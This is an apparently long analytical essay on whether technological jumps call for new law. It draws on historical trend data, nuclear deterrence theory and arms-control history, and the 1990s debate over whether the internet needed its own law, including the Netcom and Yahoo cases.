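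Jumps were most common in what AI Impacts calls product features, which are desirable qualities, such as a ship's size, that are not a product's main purpose. The 16 trends in such features averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Three trends came close to measuring overall value, and none had a jump, though Grace notes that they were particularly hard to measure. So a leap in one feature is weak evidence of a leap in usefulness. For example, the first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was a great advance for short messages, but a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words.

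### The printing press and the *Great Eastern*

The printing press is not on the list, although AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* puts Western European output 180 years ahead of trend in 1500, some sixty years after Gutenberg's invention. The series has only one point per century up to then, and output was also 161 years ahead in 900 and 134 years ahead in 1200. English book prices fell steeply after 1450, but they may have fallen about as steeply a century earlier, when paper replaced parchment. The price record before 1450 consists of 32 quotations for manuscripts of varying size and quality.

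"No robust jump" here means that the data are too poor to show whether there was one. By one estimate, printing cut the labour cost of a book by a factor of 341. If anyone had recorded pages produced per worker per hour, a graph of those figures would probably show an enormous break.

With the *Great Eastern*, the difficulty is which curve to draw. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's iron steamship of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the largest ships of the Royal Navy, as a stand-in for large ships in general. Against an exponential trend, it was 416 years ahead in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in displacement. But the navy's ships had been growing faster than an exponential, and a hyperbola fits them well:

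tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants, and c is negative, so the denominator shrinks every year and reaches zero in about 1869. The *Great Eastern*'s tonnage was 11 years ahead of this curve, and its displacement was 13 years ahead of a similar one.

The tonnage curve predicts ships of unlimited size by 1869, so measured against it, any ship launched in 1858, however large, would be at most 11 years early. That prediction makes the curve an odd standard of normal progress, even though it fit the earlier data. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere didn't use a curve and instead counted the years until somebody built a longer ship. That happened in 1899, which makes the jump 41 years.

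Sempere's estimate for journeys around the world also depended on which quantity he extrapolated. The arrival of fast liners and trains by 1870 amounted to 740 years of progress at the earlier rate if he extrapolated the number of days, and 1,986 years if he extrapolated its logarithm. Extrapolating the number of days in a straight line would eventually give negative journey times.

### How uneven ordinary progress is

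Counting in years also exaggerates jumps in slow fields and shrinks them in fast ones. Explosives took 500 years to double in strength, so a bomb only twice as strong as its predecessors would have counted as a 500-year jump. In a field that doubles every two years, as the number of transistors on a chip did for decades, a 2,250-fold leap would count as only about 22 years. It makes sense to report the multiple along with the years.

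Another approach is to measure how far a new result falls outside the field's usual fluctuations. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) modeled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's value is the previous year's plus an average change and a random shock. They tested the model on 53 technologies by forecasting from past data alone and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

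A hypothetical technology's cost falls by 10 percent a year, with shocks whose standard deviation is 0.15 on the logarithmic scale. A fall of 25 percent in one year would be about 1.2 standard deviations beyond the forecast, which is not unusual. A fall of 50 percent would be nearly four standard deviations beyond it, and should almost never happen if the shocks follow a bell curve. Yet under AI Impacts' formula, that halving is a jump of less than six years, which is too small to count. The random walk is probably the better test for a fast-moving field with good data, but it doesn't help with explosives because the early data are too sparse.

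Small jumps in technological capabilities are common. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used about 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components to track the frontier in 29 capabilities for *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*. They counted a gain of more than about 26 percent between successive observations as a substantial advance. Of 63 episodes of such advances, 49 lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79 percent of the gain on average, though this figure is high partly because the researchers selected periods that opened with a big gain.

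*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) describes a similar pattern in nine fields, including superconductors, AI benchmarks and Formula 1. Most records come in short bursts, separated by unusually long runs of unsuccessful attempts. A field that sets three records in quick succession after a long standstill may therefore be behaving normally, but a commentator who first notices it during the burst will easily mistake the burst for a break with the past.

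### Jumps, faster growth and thresholds

A technology can also depart from its old trend without a sudden jump. According to Farmer and Lafond, the inflation-adjusted price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. That is slightly more than the factor by which the first nuclear weapons exceeded earlier explosives, but the decline took 57 years, and anyone who followed prices could see it happening.

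The clearest effect of the printing press was also on the pace of change. The doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43. Each year now brought about as much proportional growth as 2.4 years had before, so no single year would have looked like a jump. After about seventy years, though, output would have been a century ahead of the old trend. Legislators may find this harder to handle than a jump of the same size, because they can adjust a rule once after a jump but have to keep adjusting it under faster growth.

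Jumps and sharp changes in the rate of progress often occur together. Grace counted 15 trends with such a change, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls the overlap a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a jump is some evidence that further rapid progress is coming.

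Steady progress can also produce a jump by crossing a threshold. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber nonstop across the Atlantic at an average of 106 knots. That was about four times the speed of the fastest liner, and AI Impacts puts the jump at 351 years of progress at the previous rate. But the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking liner in 1909, so it would have been about six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the ocean. The crossing needs a range of about 1,600 miles, which it didn't have. Aircraft got faster for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record, and all of that improvement entered the record at once when their range became sufficient.

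Thresholds make some jumps predictable. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic. Anyone who saw in the early 1950s that rockets were improving faster than aircraft could have worked out that the first missile to cross the ocean would break the speed record by a huge margin. Plotting the underlying quantity, in this case the speed and range of rockets, can help show whether such a jump is a break with the past. The jump is still real for anyone who depends on the threshold. A coastal defence that relied on hours of warning would have failed in 1957 even if rockets had improved smoothly.

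### Jumps and importance

The size of a technology's jump over its predecessors is a poor guide to how much it matters. The steamship *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years and never filled its holds. The Paris Gun, which Germany built to shell Paris from 75 miles away, was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city and kept wearing out its barrels. The first Atlantic telegraph cable failed after about a month.

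Penicillin did not produce a sudden drop in American syphilis cases or deaths equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Deaths fell fastest slightly before it came into wide use, and it may not have been much more effective than the drug it replaced. Its great advantage was that it was far less unpleasant to take, so more patients would accept treatment, but nobody had tracked that over time.

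Economists had found no trace of printing's effects in national productivity or income, but *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) found them by comparing cities. Cities with a press before 1500 grew 60 percent faster over the following century than similar cities without one. Printers might have gone to cities that were already about to prosper, so Dittmar also used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had worked, to estimate the effect. Cities nearer Mainz tended to get presses earlier, but they had not grown any faster than more distant cities before printing. He still found the effect. He attributes it partly to printed arithmetic books and merchants' manuals, which a graph of book output would not have suggested.

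The method also requires at least two earlier records, so it cannot assess a technology that does something for the first time. For example, police in California were the first to identify a murderer from his distant cousins' DNA, so there was no earlier trend to compare this with. Even for explosives, the metric covers only properties that old and new weapons share. Strength per kilogram leaves out radioactive fallout, which TNT does not produce, and does not predict how governments would respond to the bomb.

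## From physical break to new institutions: nuclear weapons

Nobody had to prove that the atomic bomb was different, because one aircraft could now do what had previously taken thousands of flights. People immediately asked what else had to change. Some concluded that great powers could no longer risk fighting one another. Others thought that having independent great powers was itself too dangerous, and wanted to put atomic energy, or even government itself, under international control. Both groups agreed about the physics, but that did little to settle which institutions were needed.

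### Why neither side could win

Before 1945, an air defence could let some attackers through and still succeed. In *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), the American strategist Bernard Brodie recalled a day in August 1944 when the British shot down 97 of 101 flying bombs. Londoners would not have considered the defence a success if the other four had carried atomic warheads. Brodie therefore wanted the United States first of all to make sure that it could strike back. He wrote that the armed forces had existed to win wars, but that their main job from now on would be to prevent them (reprinted in Arms Control Wonk, 2012).

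The political scientist Robert Jervis developed this idea into the theory of the nuclear revolution and published his main book on it in 1989. *Book Review Roundtable* collects essays by defenders and critics thirty years later, with an introduction by the historian Francis Gavin and a reply by Jervis.

The theory applies once each of two rivals has a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's society. A country can then strike first, or win every battle, and still lose its cities, so neither side can win enough to make the war worth fighting. The theory did not yet apply in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons and could have used them without fear of nuclear retaliation.

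The same fear applies to wars that begin without nuclear weapons. Two governments may intend to keep a border war limited, but an accident, a false alarm or a desperate commander could make it nuclear. Suppose a country would lose a thousand times as much in a nuclear war as it could gain from a small conventional one. If the chance of escalation is above about one in a thousand, the expected loss from the small war is greater than the expected gain.

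Past a certain point, extra weapons add almost nothing. Charles Glaser, a defender of the theory, estimates in Gavin's roundtable that a retaliating state would have to hit between tens and a few hundred targets to bring down its rival's society. The Cold War superpowers each deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads, so an attacker could have destroyed 98 percent of them and left 200. On this reasoning, arms races and missile defences are a waste of money, allies and buffer territory matter less, and a state with a secure force need not worry much when another country acquires one. Crises should also be rare, because a state defending what it has usually cares more than the one trying to take it, and will hold out longer.

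### What nuclear-armed states did

*Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey 2023) reviews four books that compare these predictions with the record, one by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press and one each by Brendan Green, Mark Bell and Gavin.

| Prediction for nuclear-armed rivals | What happened |
|---|---|
| No major war with one another | None so far, though India and Pakistan fought limited conflicts in 1999 and 2025 |
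| No race for superiority | The United States accepted equal numbers in the 1970s but kept improving its ability to destroy Soviet forces |
| Few crises | Severe superpower crises between 1958 and 1962, few afterwards |
| Alliances matter less | The United States kept its alliances through the Cold War and later enlarged NATO |
| Little fear of new nuclear states | American governments spent decades trying to stop other countries from getting the bomb |

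The worst crises came before the Soviet Union had a secure second-strike force, so the record on crises fits the theory better than it first appears to. The arms race is much harder to explain. Lieber and Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* that better sensors and more accurate missiles can make a once-secure force vulnerable. Brendan Green found in declassified papers that American leaders of the 1970s thought the same. They used arms control to limit the number of missiles because they feared the Soviets would outbuild them, but kept competing on quality because they expected to win there.

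Soviet leaders had even more reason to worry. Austin Long, another contributor to Gavin's roundtable, quotes a 1980s memorandum in which a Soviet defence adviser estimated that the country's land-based missiles could hit 80 targets in retaliation, when planners thought they needed to hit 200. Retaliation also depended on someone being able to order it, which a count of 10,000 warheads does not show. After Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982, Soviet officers were anxious about who had the authority to give that order. The Soviets later deployed a semi-automatic system that could release the weapons under certain conditions if the leadership was dead.

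Gavin thinks the United States competed because it wanted freedom of action. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) notes that the country had faced almost no threat of conquest since 1865, yet it spent more on nuclear weapons than anyone else. In Gavin's view, Americans opposed proliferation, even though new nuclear states might behave cautiously, because the United States could no longer coerce a small country that had a bomb. Bell adds that governments have many aims besides survival and may use a nuclear arsenal as a shield while they pursue them. He argues that a bolder nuclear posture encouraged Pakistan to start the Kargil War of 1999.

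These findings refute the prediction that competition would end. But the critics in all four books accept that nuclear weapons have made major war less likely, although statistical studies that allow for other causes of war give mixed results. Avey asks why the critics accept this, given how much else they think the theory gets wrong. His answer is that their evidence may support this one prediction. If forces are vulnerable and chains of command are fragile, leaders have more reason to fear that a small war will escalate.

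### Leaders and planners

Defenders of the theory reply that its critics focused on military planners when they should have looked at political leaders. Craig and Amadae (2021), in *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, accept that the American military planned throughout the Cold War to win a nuclear war. But in the crises over Berlin and Cuba, when war was a real possibility, American leaders made major concessions despite their huge nuclear advantage. Craig and Amadae also argue that a government can keep up an irrational policy for decades. The United States, for example, refused to recognise Communist China for thirty years, and most historians now regard that as a mistake driven by domestic politics.

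In Mahnken's *Book Review Roundtable* on Brendan Green's book, Scott Sagan gives an example of the gap between what leaders ordered and what planners produced. A 1974 presidential directive called for options that would spare Soviet cities, in the hope that the Soviets would spare American ones. In the 1980s, officials discovered that the targeting staff had defined "city" in a way that meant a strike intended to spare the cities would have obliterated all of them.

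Jervis himself admitted that American leaders had wanted to escape mutual vulnerability more than he had realised, and that he had wrongly assumed Soviet submarines were safe. He still thought leaders on both sides conducted foreign policy as if all-out war would be an unimaginable disaster. D'Ambruoso (2021), in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution*, also maintains that the theory explains much of what nuclear-armed states do.

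If this defence treats cautious governments as confirming the theory and competitive ones as making a mistake, no behaviour could count against it. Jervis knew about the problem and said he had played it down in 1989 because he was also trying to change American policy. A narrower claim is still defensible, namely that mutual vulnerability changed the risks leaders would take in a crisis but not what their armed forces bought.

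### Would there have been peace anyway?

Even the narrower claim is disputed. In 1988 John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* that the world after 1945 might have turned out much the same without the bomb. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and those who remembered it did not want another. Both superpowers were fairly content with what they had won. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over invasion, and both sides expected any war between them to escalate. Stalin also knew how much American industry could produce in a long war, because the United States had sent him 409,526 trucks and more than half a pound of food a day for every Soviet soldier.

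Mueller compares nuclear war to a jump from the fiftieth floor and conventional war to a jump from the fifth. The first is more terrifying, but hardly anyone who enjoys life would attempt either. Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, replies that most Germans and Japanese survived the Second World War, and many prospered. A government planning a conventional war can hope for a quick victory, as Germany won in 1940, and if that fails it has months or years to negotiate. A nuclear war could destroy both sides within days. Jervis thinks a large enough difference in quantity becomes a difference in quality, and that nuclear weapons differ from conventional ones by that much.

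The long peace is weaker evidence on this question than people think. Suppose that before 1945 major wars between the strongest states came at random about twice a century. The chance of eighty years without one would then be e^(−1.6), or about 20 percent, even if nothing had changed. The peace therefore multiplies the odds that something changed by at most five, and it fits Mueller's list of causes as well as it fits the bomb. In *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (Cato Institute, 2018), Mueller called the case for nuclear deterrence a "grand counterfactual". The behaviour of leaders in crises is better evidence, and it favours Jervis, since Kennedy's advisers in 1962 were not worrying about American industrial capacity, such as truck production.

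### The Baruch Plan and what came instead

In 1945 Albert Einstein argued that only a world government could make people safe from the bomb. The book containing Brodie's chapter, by Dunn, Brodie and colleagues, ended with a chapter on a more modest remedy, the international control of atomic weapons. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report had also recommended international control. Under its plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, on the ground that inspectors could not reliably police countries that ran such plants themselves.

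The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding a rule that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy the weapons and agree on controls afterwards. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet agreement.

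The bomb was unprecedented, and existing arrangements offered no way to control it. But the American and Soviet governments still did not trust each other. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to open their mines and laboratories to foreigners while the Americans kept their bombs and their knowledge. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm with no means of checking whether anyone else was building a bomb.

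The size of the physical break made this problem worse. A country that hides a hundred tanks from inspectors gains very little, but one that hides ten bombs after everyone else has disarmed could dictate terms to its neighbours. The power of the bomb therefore made control desirable but also made any gap in it intolerable. A less demanding plan might have done better, but Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, before there was any plan to reject. Deterrence also had a practical advantage over world government because a country could adopt it without anyone else's consent.

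Meanwhile, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, which needed no foreign agreement. The act gave the American government a monopoly on the material for bombs and restricted information about making them, regardless of who had come up with it. It even cut off Britain, which had helped to build the first bombs. The act was a radical exception to ordinary rules on property and publication, but it did not keep the secret for long. Soviet spies already had much of the information, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

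International control returned in a weaker form. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in 1957, does not own countries' nuclear material but sends inspectors to check what they do with it. The inspectors' basic method, called safeguards, is close to auditing. Operators declare how much material they hold, and inspectors compare these declarations with what they find. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept these inspections. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 keep theirs and promise to negotiate on disarmament.

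In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably only part of the reason, because American promises to defend allies gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to build their own, and many others never wanted one. Inspectors missed a secret programme in Iraq before 1991, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Still, the inspection system, which leaves governments in charge of their own nuclear plants, has lasted more than half a century, whereas the plan to take those plants away from them was never carried out.

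### The nuclear taboo

People also make nuclear weapons exceptional by treating them that way. The smallest American nuclear warhead of the 1960s could explode with the force of about ten tons of TNT, roughly the same as the largest conventional bomb the United States has used since. The warhead would also have released deadly radiation. Despite the similar blast, firing it would have caused an international crisis, whereas dropping the conventional bomb in Afghanistan in 2017 did not.

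Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist, calls the rule behind this reaction the nuclear taboo. She argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why the United States has not used the bomb since 1945, because it held back even in wars against countries without nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam. The bomb's physical power did not automatically create the taboo. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they somehow had to destroy it, and in the following years American forces acquired atomic artillery. The two men saw the taboo as an obstacle, which is good evidence that it already existed. This does not show that morality alone stopped them, since they also had to consider the Soviet Union and the precedent they would set.

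The taboo may be weaker than it looks. When Daryl Press, Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imaginary strike on al-Qaeda, they found little sign of a moral bar to nuclear use. Support depended mostly on whether the weapon would work better than a conventional one. Later surveys that drew attention to the laws of war found that objections to killing civilians did matter. A president might not decide as survey respondents do, but such results make it hard to believe that nuclear use is unthinkable.

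Larkin and Goddard (2025), in *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, think the debate has treated the taboo on nuclear use too much as something that either holds or collapses. Leaders choose among several moral rules, and one rule can undermine another. For example, a small, precise nuclear weapon might kill fewer people than a long conventional battle, so someone could make a humanitarian argument for using it. Some strategists want such weapons because enemies would find threats to use them more believable. Others fear that leaders would be more willing to use them. Larkin and Goddard say nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

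Treating nuclear weapons as a separate subject can also hide risks. According to a project description in CORDIS, the EU's research database, "nuclear exceptionalism" among scholars has led to the neglect of missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. A government that sees such a missile coming cannot tell which kind of warhead it carries, and experts who study only nuclear or only conventional weapons may miss this problem.

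### Uranium miners

In *Being Nuclear* (2012), the historian Gabrielle Hecht shows that whether people counted uranium ore as nuclear depended on what they wanted from it. In the 1950s, South Africa's uranium helped it win a seat on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board. By 1968 the agency's safeguards rules excluded mines and ore-processing plants from the list of nuclear facilities, which suited countries that wanted to sell uranium like any other metal. Hecht cites a 1995 US government report that listed no nuclear activities in Gabon, Niger or Namibia, although their mines supplied more than a fifth of the uranium for power plants in Europe, the United States and Japan.

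This mattered to the miners because uranium ore gives off radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. Reactor workers had dose limits and badges to measure their exposure, while many African miners had neither for years. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission bought the ore but similarly did not regulate the air in the mines, because it held that its legal authority began only once the ore had left the ground. Many miners, including many Navajo, died of lung cancer. In 1990 Congress apologised and offered $100,000 to each miner who had fallen ill, or to the miner's family.

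Mine owners also wanted to save money, and colonial officials often cared little about African workers, so the word "nuclear" was not the only cause. But the cases have the same fault as the genetic privacy laws that left out family history. A rule limiting radon in any workplace would have protected the miners whether or not anyone called the mine nuclear.

### The International Court of Justice

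In 1996 the International Court of Justice had to decide how far the special character of nuclear weapons changed the law, after the UN General Assembly asked whether international law ever permits a country to threaten or use them. The court found no treaty that banned nuclear weapons completely. Some governments argued that old bans on poison covered them because radiation poisons people, but the court held that those bans applied only to weapons whose main purpose is to poison.

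Most humanitarian law is older than the bomb, but the court then held that its principles cover every kind of weapon, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future". Armies must therefore distinguish civilians from soldiers and avoid causing unnecessary suffering, whatever weapons they use.

The judges also said they had to take account of the bomb's "unique characteristics", including its power to harm future generations. They applied the ordinary rules to these characteristics and did not treat them as a reason for new rules. Because nuclear weapons do so much uncontrolled damage, the court concluded that using them would generally break humanitarian law. But it could not say whether this held "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president's casting vote decided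 it.

The old rules were therefore workable for most uses of nuclear weapons, but they did not settle the case that nuclear deterrence depends on. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty that bans the weapons. It binds only the countries that join, and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

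## Checking whether existing rules fail: the internet and the law

The judges in The Hague applied rules older than the nuclear bomb to it and said where those rules gave an answer and where they did not. Anyone who claims that a technology needs its own law can do the same with the rule-failure test, which means applying existing rules to concrete cases to see whether the results are workable and acceptable. A rule can fail by giving no answer, by giving conflicting answers, or by giving a clear answer that nobody can enforce or that almost everyone would reject. In the 1990s, American lawyers claimed that existing law failed in all these ways when they debated whether the internet needed its own law.

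### The law of the horse

Johnson and Post (1996), in *Law And Borders*, made the boldest case for a separate law for the internet. They began with four reasons for tying law to territory: a government has power over the people and things inside its borders, most acts have their main effects nearby, the people affected have the best claim to make the rules, and travellers who cross a border know that the rules may change. Johnson and Post thought none of these reasons held on the internet, where a website in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than one in Belgium does, and readers often don't know where a website is.

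Minnesota's attorney general claimed the right to regulate gambling on foreign web pages because people in Minnesota could open them. Johnson and Post replied that Singapore or Iraq could then regulate American websites on the same ground, and every page would have to obey every country's law. They proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place, where users and system operators would make the rules. Governments would defer to those rules unless the rules harmed the vital interests of people who never used it.

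In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, argued that internet law was not a distinct subject. Courts decide many cases about horses, involving sales, kicks, racing licences and veterinary care, but he thought a course on "the law of the horse" would be a bad way to learn law, because the principles come from contract, property and tort. The internet made copying cheaper, as printing and photocopiers had done, and he thought this might require more prosecutors but not a "change in legal substance".

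Easterbrook also noted that courts had still not settled how far researchers may photocopy journal articles. When a rule works badly online, it is useful to check whether it worked just as badly before. If it did, the remedy is to repair the rule for everyone. A vague copyright exception is a problem with copyright law, and the internet only makes more people run into it.

He also argued that lawyers, himself included, understood computers too poorly to write good rules for them, and that whatever he knew would be out of date in five years. That is a good reason for legislators to go slowly, but it isn't evidence that the old rules will work, because predicting whether they will also requires knowing how the technology will develop.

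### When several countries' laws apply

Conflict of laws is the body of rules that courts use when a dispute touches more than one country or state. Goldsmith argued in *Against Cyberanarchy* that Johnson and Post had an outdated picture of these rules. Nineteenth-century judges looked for the one place where an act had happened and applied its law. By the 1990s, several countries could legitimately regulate the same act if it had substantial effects in each of them. For example, the US Supreme Court had applied American competition law to London reinsurers because their conduct harmed insurance buyers in America, even though it was legal in England. Overlapping claims to regulate a website were therefore an ordinary result of international trade. In *Regulation of the Internet* (1998), Goldsmith complained that writers on the subject had an "obsessive focus on what is new".

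Goldsmith accepted that people online could make many of their own rules. For example, anyone who bought a Dell computer from the company's website agreed that Texas law would govern claims about the site. But contracts bind only the people who agree to them. Someone libeled on a website may never have visited it, and the victims of a price-fixing deal made by email never agreed to the deal. Governments have mandatory laws partly to protect such people.

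Goldsmith also thought the threat of every country's law applying at once was exaggerated, because a government can usually punish only people who have a presence or property within its reach. If the publisher is abroad, the government can still act against local internet providers and users. A law can be effective even if some people get round these measures. He claimed only that governments could regulate the internet and had the right to, and left open whether they should.

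Post answered that a rule can work for a few cases and fail for millions. He imagined a New York law professor in about 1900 who wrongly insists that the telegraph changes nothing because a telegram is just a faster letter. Faster transport and communication helped to overturn the old territorial rules, which led to the "settled" rules Goldsmith relied on. Post also imagined a map with a light at the place of every event that affects Singapore. In 1450 nearly all the lights would have been in or near Singapore, and most would still have been there in 1950. The lights for online events would be scattered all over the world.

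Suppose each country has a 1 percent chance of banning a particular page, and countries decide independently. If people in 190 countries can open the page, the chance that at least one country bans it is 1 − 0.99^190, or about 85 percent. For a bookseller who posts catalogues to three countries, the chance is about 3 percent. Goldsmith could reply that the only bans that count are those a country can enforce against the publisher, so a blogger who never leaves their home country faces a 1 percent chance. But a company with offices in fifty countries faces a chance of about 40 percent for each page it carries. Goldsmith's answer is therefore much stronger for individuals than for the large companies that carry most of what they write.

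Post's best evidence came from a copyright case. In 1995 Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister turned critic, posted writings by the church's founder to an online discussion group. Netcom, his internet provider, automatically copied the messages and passed them on, keeping them for at most eleven days. Existing law clearly treated copying a protected work without permission as infringement, whether or not the copier knew about it. Applying that rule to Netcom would also have made the operator of every computer in the world that relayed the discussion group liable. Judge Ronald Whyte decided that this "does not make sense" and held that Netcom had not directly infringed.

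The rule did fail in the Netcom case, and it failed because of scale, as Post says. Whyte dealt with this by in effect requiring some deliberate act by the person who copies, and he left the rest of copyright law in place. He did not decide whether Netcom was liable for doing nothing after the copyright owner complained. So the case supports Post's claim that the rule failed, but not his and Johnson's proposal for a law of cyberspace.

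### Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo

In 2000, people were selling Nazi memorabilia on the auction pages of Yahoo, an American internet company. This was legal in the United States, but French criminal law, as summarised by UNODC, the UN's crime office, forbids publicly wearing or exhibiting uniforms, insignia and emblems that recall those of Nazi organisations. Two French groups, one of them a union of Jewish students, sued Yahoo in Paris.

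On Johnson and Post's view, a French user who typed in the American site's address had left France for another place, and French judges should not have interfered with the site's rules. But their exception for people who never go there might have covered French Jews who objected to the sales without ever opening the page. The case was simpler on Goldsmith's view, because France could regulate effects in France, and the open question was whether Yahoo could obey without removing the items for everybody else.

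That question was serious because CompuServe, an online service, had been unable to block content for Germans alone. When Bavarian officials threatened in 1995 to prosecute it over pornographic discussion groups, it blocked the groups for its customers worldwide. In the Yahoo case, the judge asked three experts whether Yahoo could limit a block to users in one country.

The experts started with figures from the French association of internet providers. About 79 percent of its members' connections had addresses that Yahoo could identify as French, and its members served 87 percent of people who went online from home. Multiplying the two gives about 69 percent, close to the experts' estimate that Yahoo could recognise some 70 percent of French users. According to the County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000), two of the experts thought Yahoo could get close to 90 percent by asking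 visitors with unclear addresses to state their nationality. The third, Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, objected that people could lie and that users all over the world would have to answer a question because of a French order.

The judge was not persuaded that the task was impossible. Yahoo already showed French advertisements to visitors it took to be in France, and it could prohibit delivery of Nazi items to French addresses. He gave the company three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about €15,000) for each day of delay.

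Early in 2001 Yahoo banned most such items from its auctions everywhere, saying it did so for its own reasons. It also sued in California, where a federal judge held that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, prevented American courts from enforcing the French orders. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006), the French court had never imposed a penalty, and the French groups did not intend to ask for one if Yahoo kept to its new policy. The appeals court voted six to five to dismiss Yahoo's suit without deciding whether the French orders were enforceable. Three of the majority thought the suit was premature, and the other three thought American courts had no power over the French groups.

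### Who was right

Goldsmith was right that territorial law could reach the internet. Johnson and Post had predicted that filters would fail because a determined user could disguise his location. Some users did, but how well a rule must work depends on its purpose. A law against displaying swastikas still largely achieves its purpose if filters miss one French collector in ten, but a law meant to keep a stolen password secret fails if a single copy gets through. Johnson and Post seem to have had the strictest purpose in mind.

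China is the largest example. In 2000 President Clinton compared its attempt to control the internet to trying "to nail Jello to the wall". Easterbrook had also written that China would have to follow the international consensus if it wanted to be connected. Wu, who wrote a book with Goldsmith on government control of the internet, observes that China managed to control it anyway. In 2010 the Chinese government adopted the phrase "internet sovereignty", meaning that foreign companies in China must obey Chinese law.

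Ordinary law also contained limits that made universal liability less likely than Johnson and Post feared. In 2002 Australia's highest court let a Melbourne businessman, Joseph Gutnick, sue the American publisher Dow Jones in Australia over an article on its website. Dow Jones warned that it would have to consider the libel law of every country. The judges answered that a person can be defamed only where he has a reputation to lose, and a publisher usually knows where that is.

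But spillover remains a problem. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court ordered Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, and a judge in California then blocked enforcement of the order in the United States. Two years later the EU's top court held that European law did not require Google to honour the "right to be forgotten" outside the EU. Courts can use location filters to apply a country's law only within that country, but they can still choose to apply it more widely.

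Johnson and Post were more accurate about domain names. They wrote that web addresses might need protection against "confusingly similar" ones, and since 1999 private panels have decided such disputes under a single international policy. *The Internet and the Persistence of Law* (Hughes 2003) treats this policy as the leading model of how countries' internet law converges without a treaty. Online platforms also write and enforce rules for billions of people. But Johnson and Post assumed that people who disliked one online space's rules would easily move to another, which is hard when all their friends or customers are in the same place.

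### Code as a kind of law

Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, answered Easterbrook by arguing that studying the internet could teach something about law in general. He compared shops with websites. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child and refuse to sell him pornography, but the owner of a website in the 1990s could not tell which visitors were children. A shopper would notice an assistant following her and writing down everything she looked at, but she would not notice a website recording the same information. The rules for shops depended on facts about the physical world that nobody had needed to write into them.

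Lessig describes four things that constrain behaviour. Law does so through the threat of punishment, social norms through the threat of disapproval, markets through prices, and what he calls architecture by making some acts difficult or impossible. For example, a highway between two neighbourhoods keeps people apart even though nobody is forbidden to cross. On the internet, the architecture is software and hardware, which Lessig calls code. A password requirement keeps people out of a page much as a locked door keeps them out of a room, and programmers can change that requirement.

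Johnson and Post treated the absence of borders as part of the internet's nature. Lessig replied that the internet "has no nature", only a design, and that governments can push companies to change that design. The Yahoo case supports his view, because the judge relied on location technology that Yahoo was already using to sell advertisements. So when a rule fails, legislators can change either the rule or the technology.

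Age checks are another example. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on making indecent material available to minors online, partly because website owners had no affordable way to check visitors' ages. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify that visitors are adults. By then age checks were widely available, though the Court's legal reasoning had also changed.

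Lessig did not entirely refute Easterbrook. He showed that the internet was worth studying, but not that it needed its own rules, and the idea of regulating through design applies equally to roads and buildings. Regulating through design also has a drawback that lawyers could miss if they looked only at whether a rule works. A person can break a law and challenge it in court, but if a programmer has removed an option, there may be nothing to disobey and no obvious person to sue. Ryan Calo and Jack Balkin later drew on this debate to ask what law robots and AI might need.

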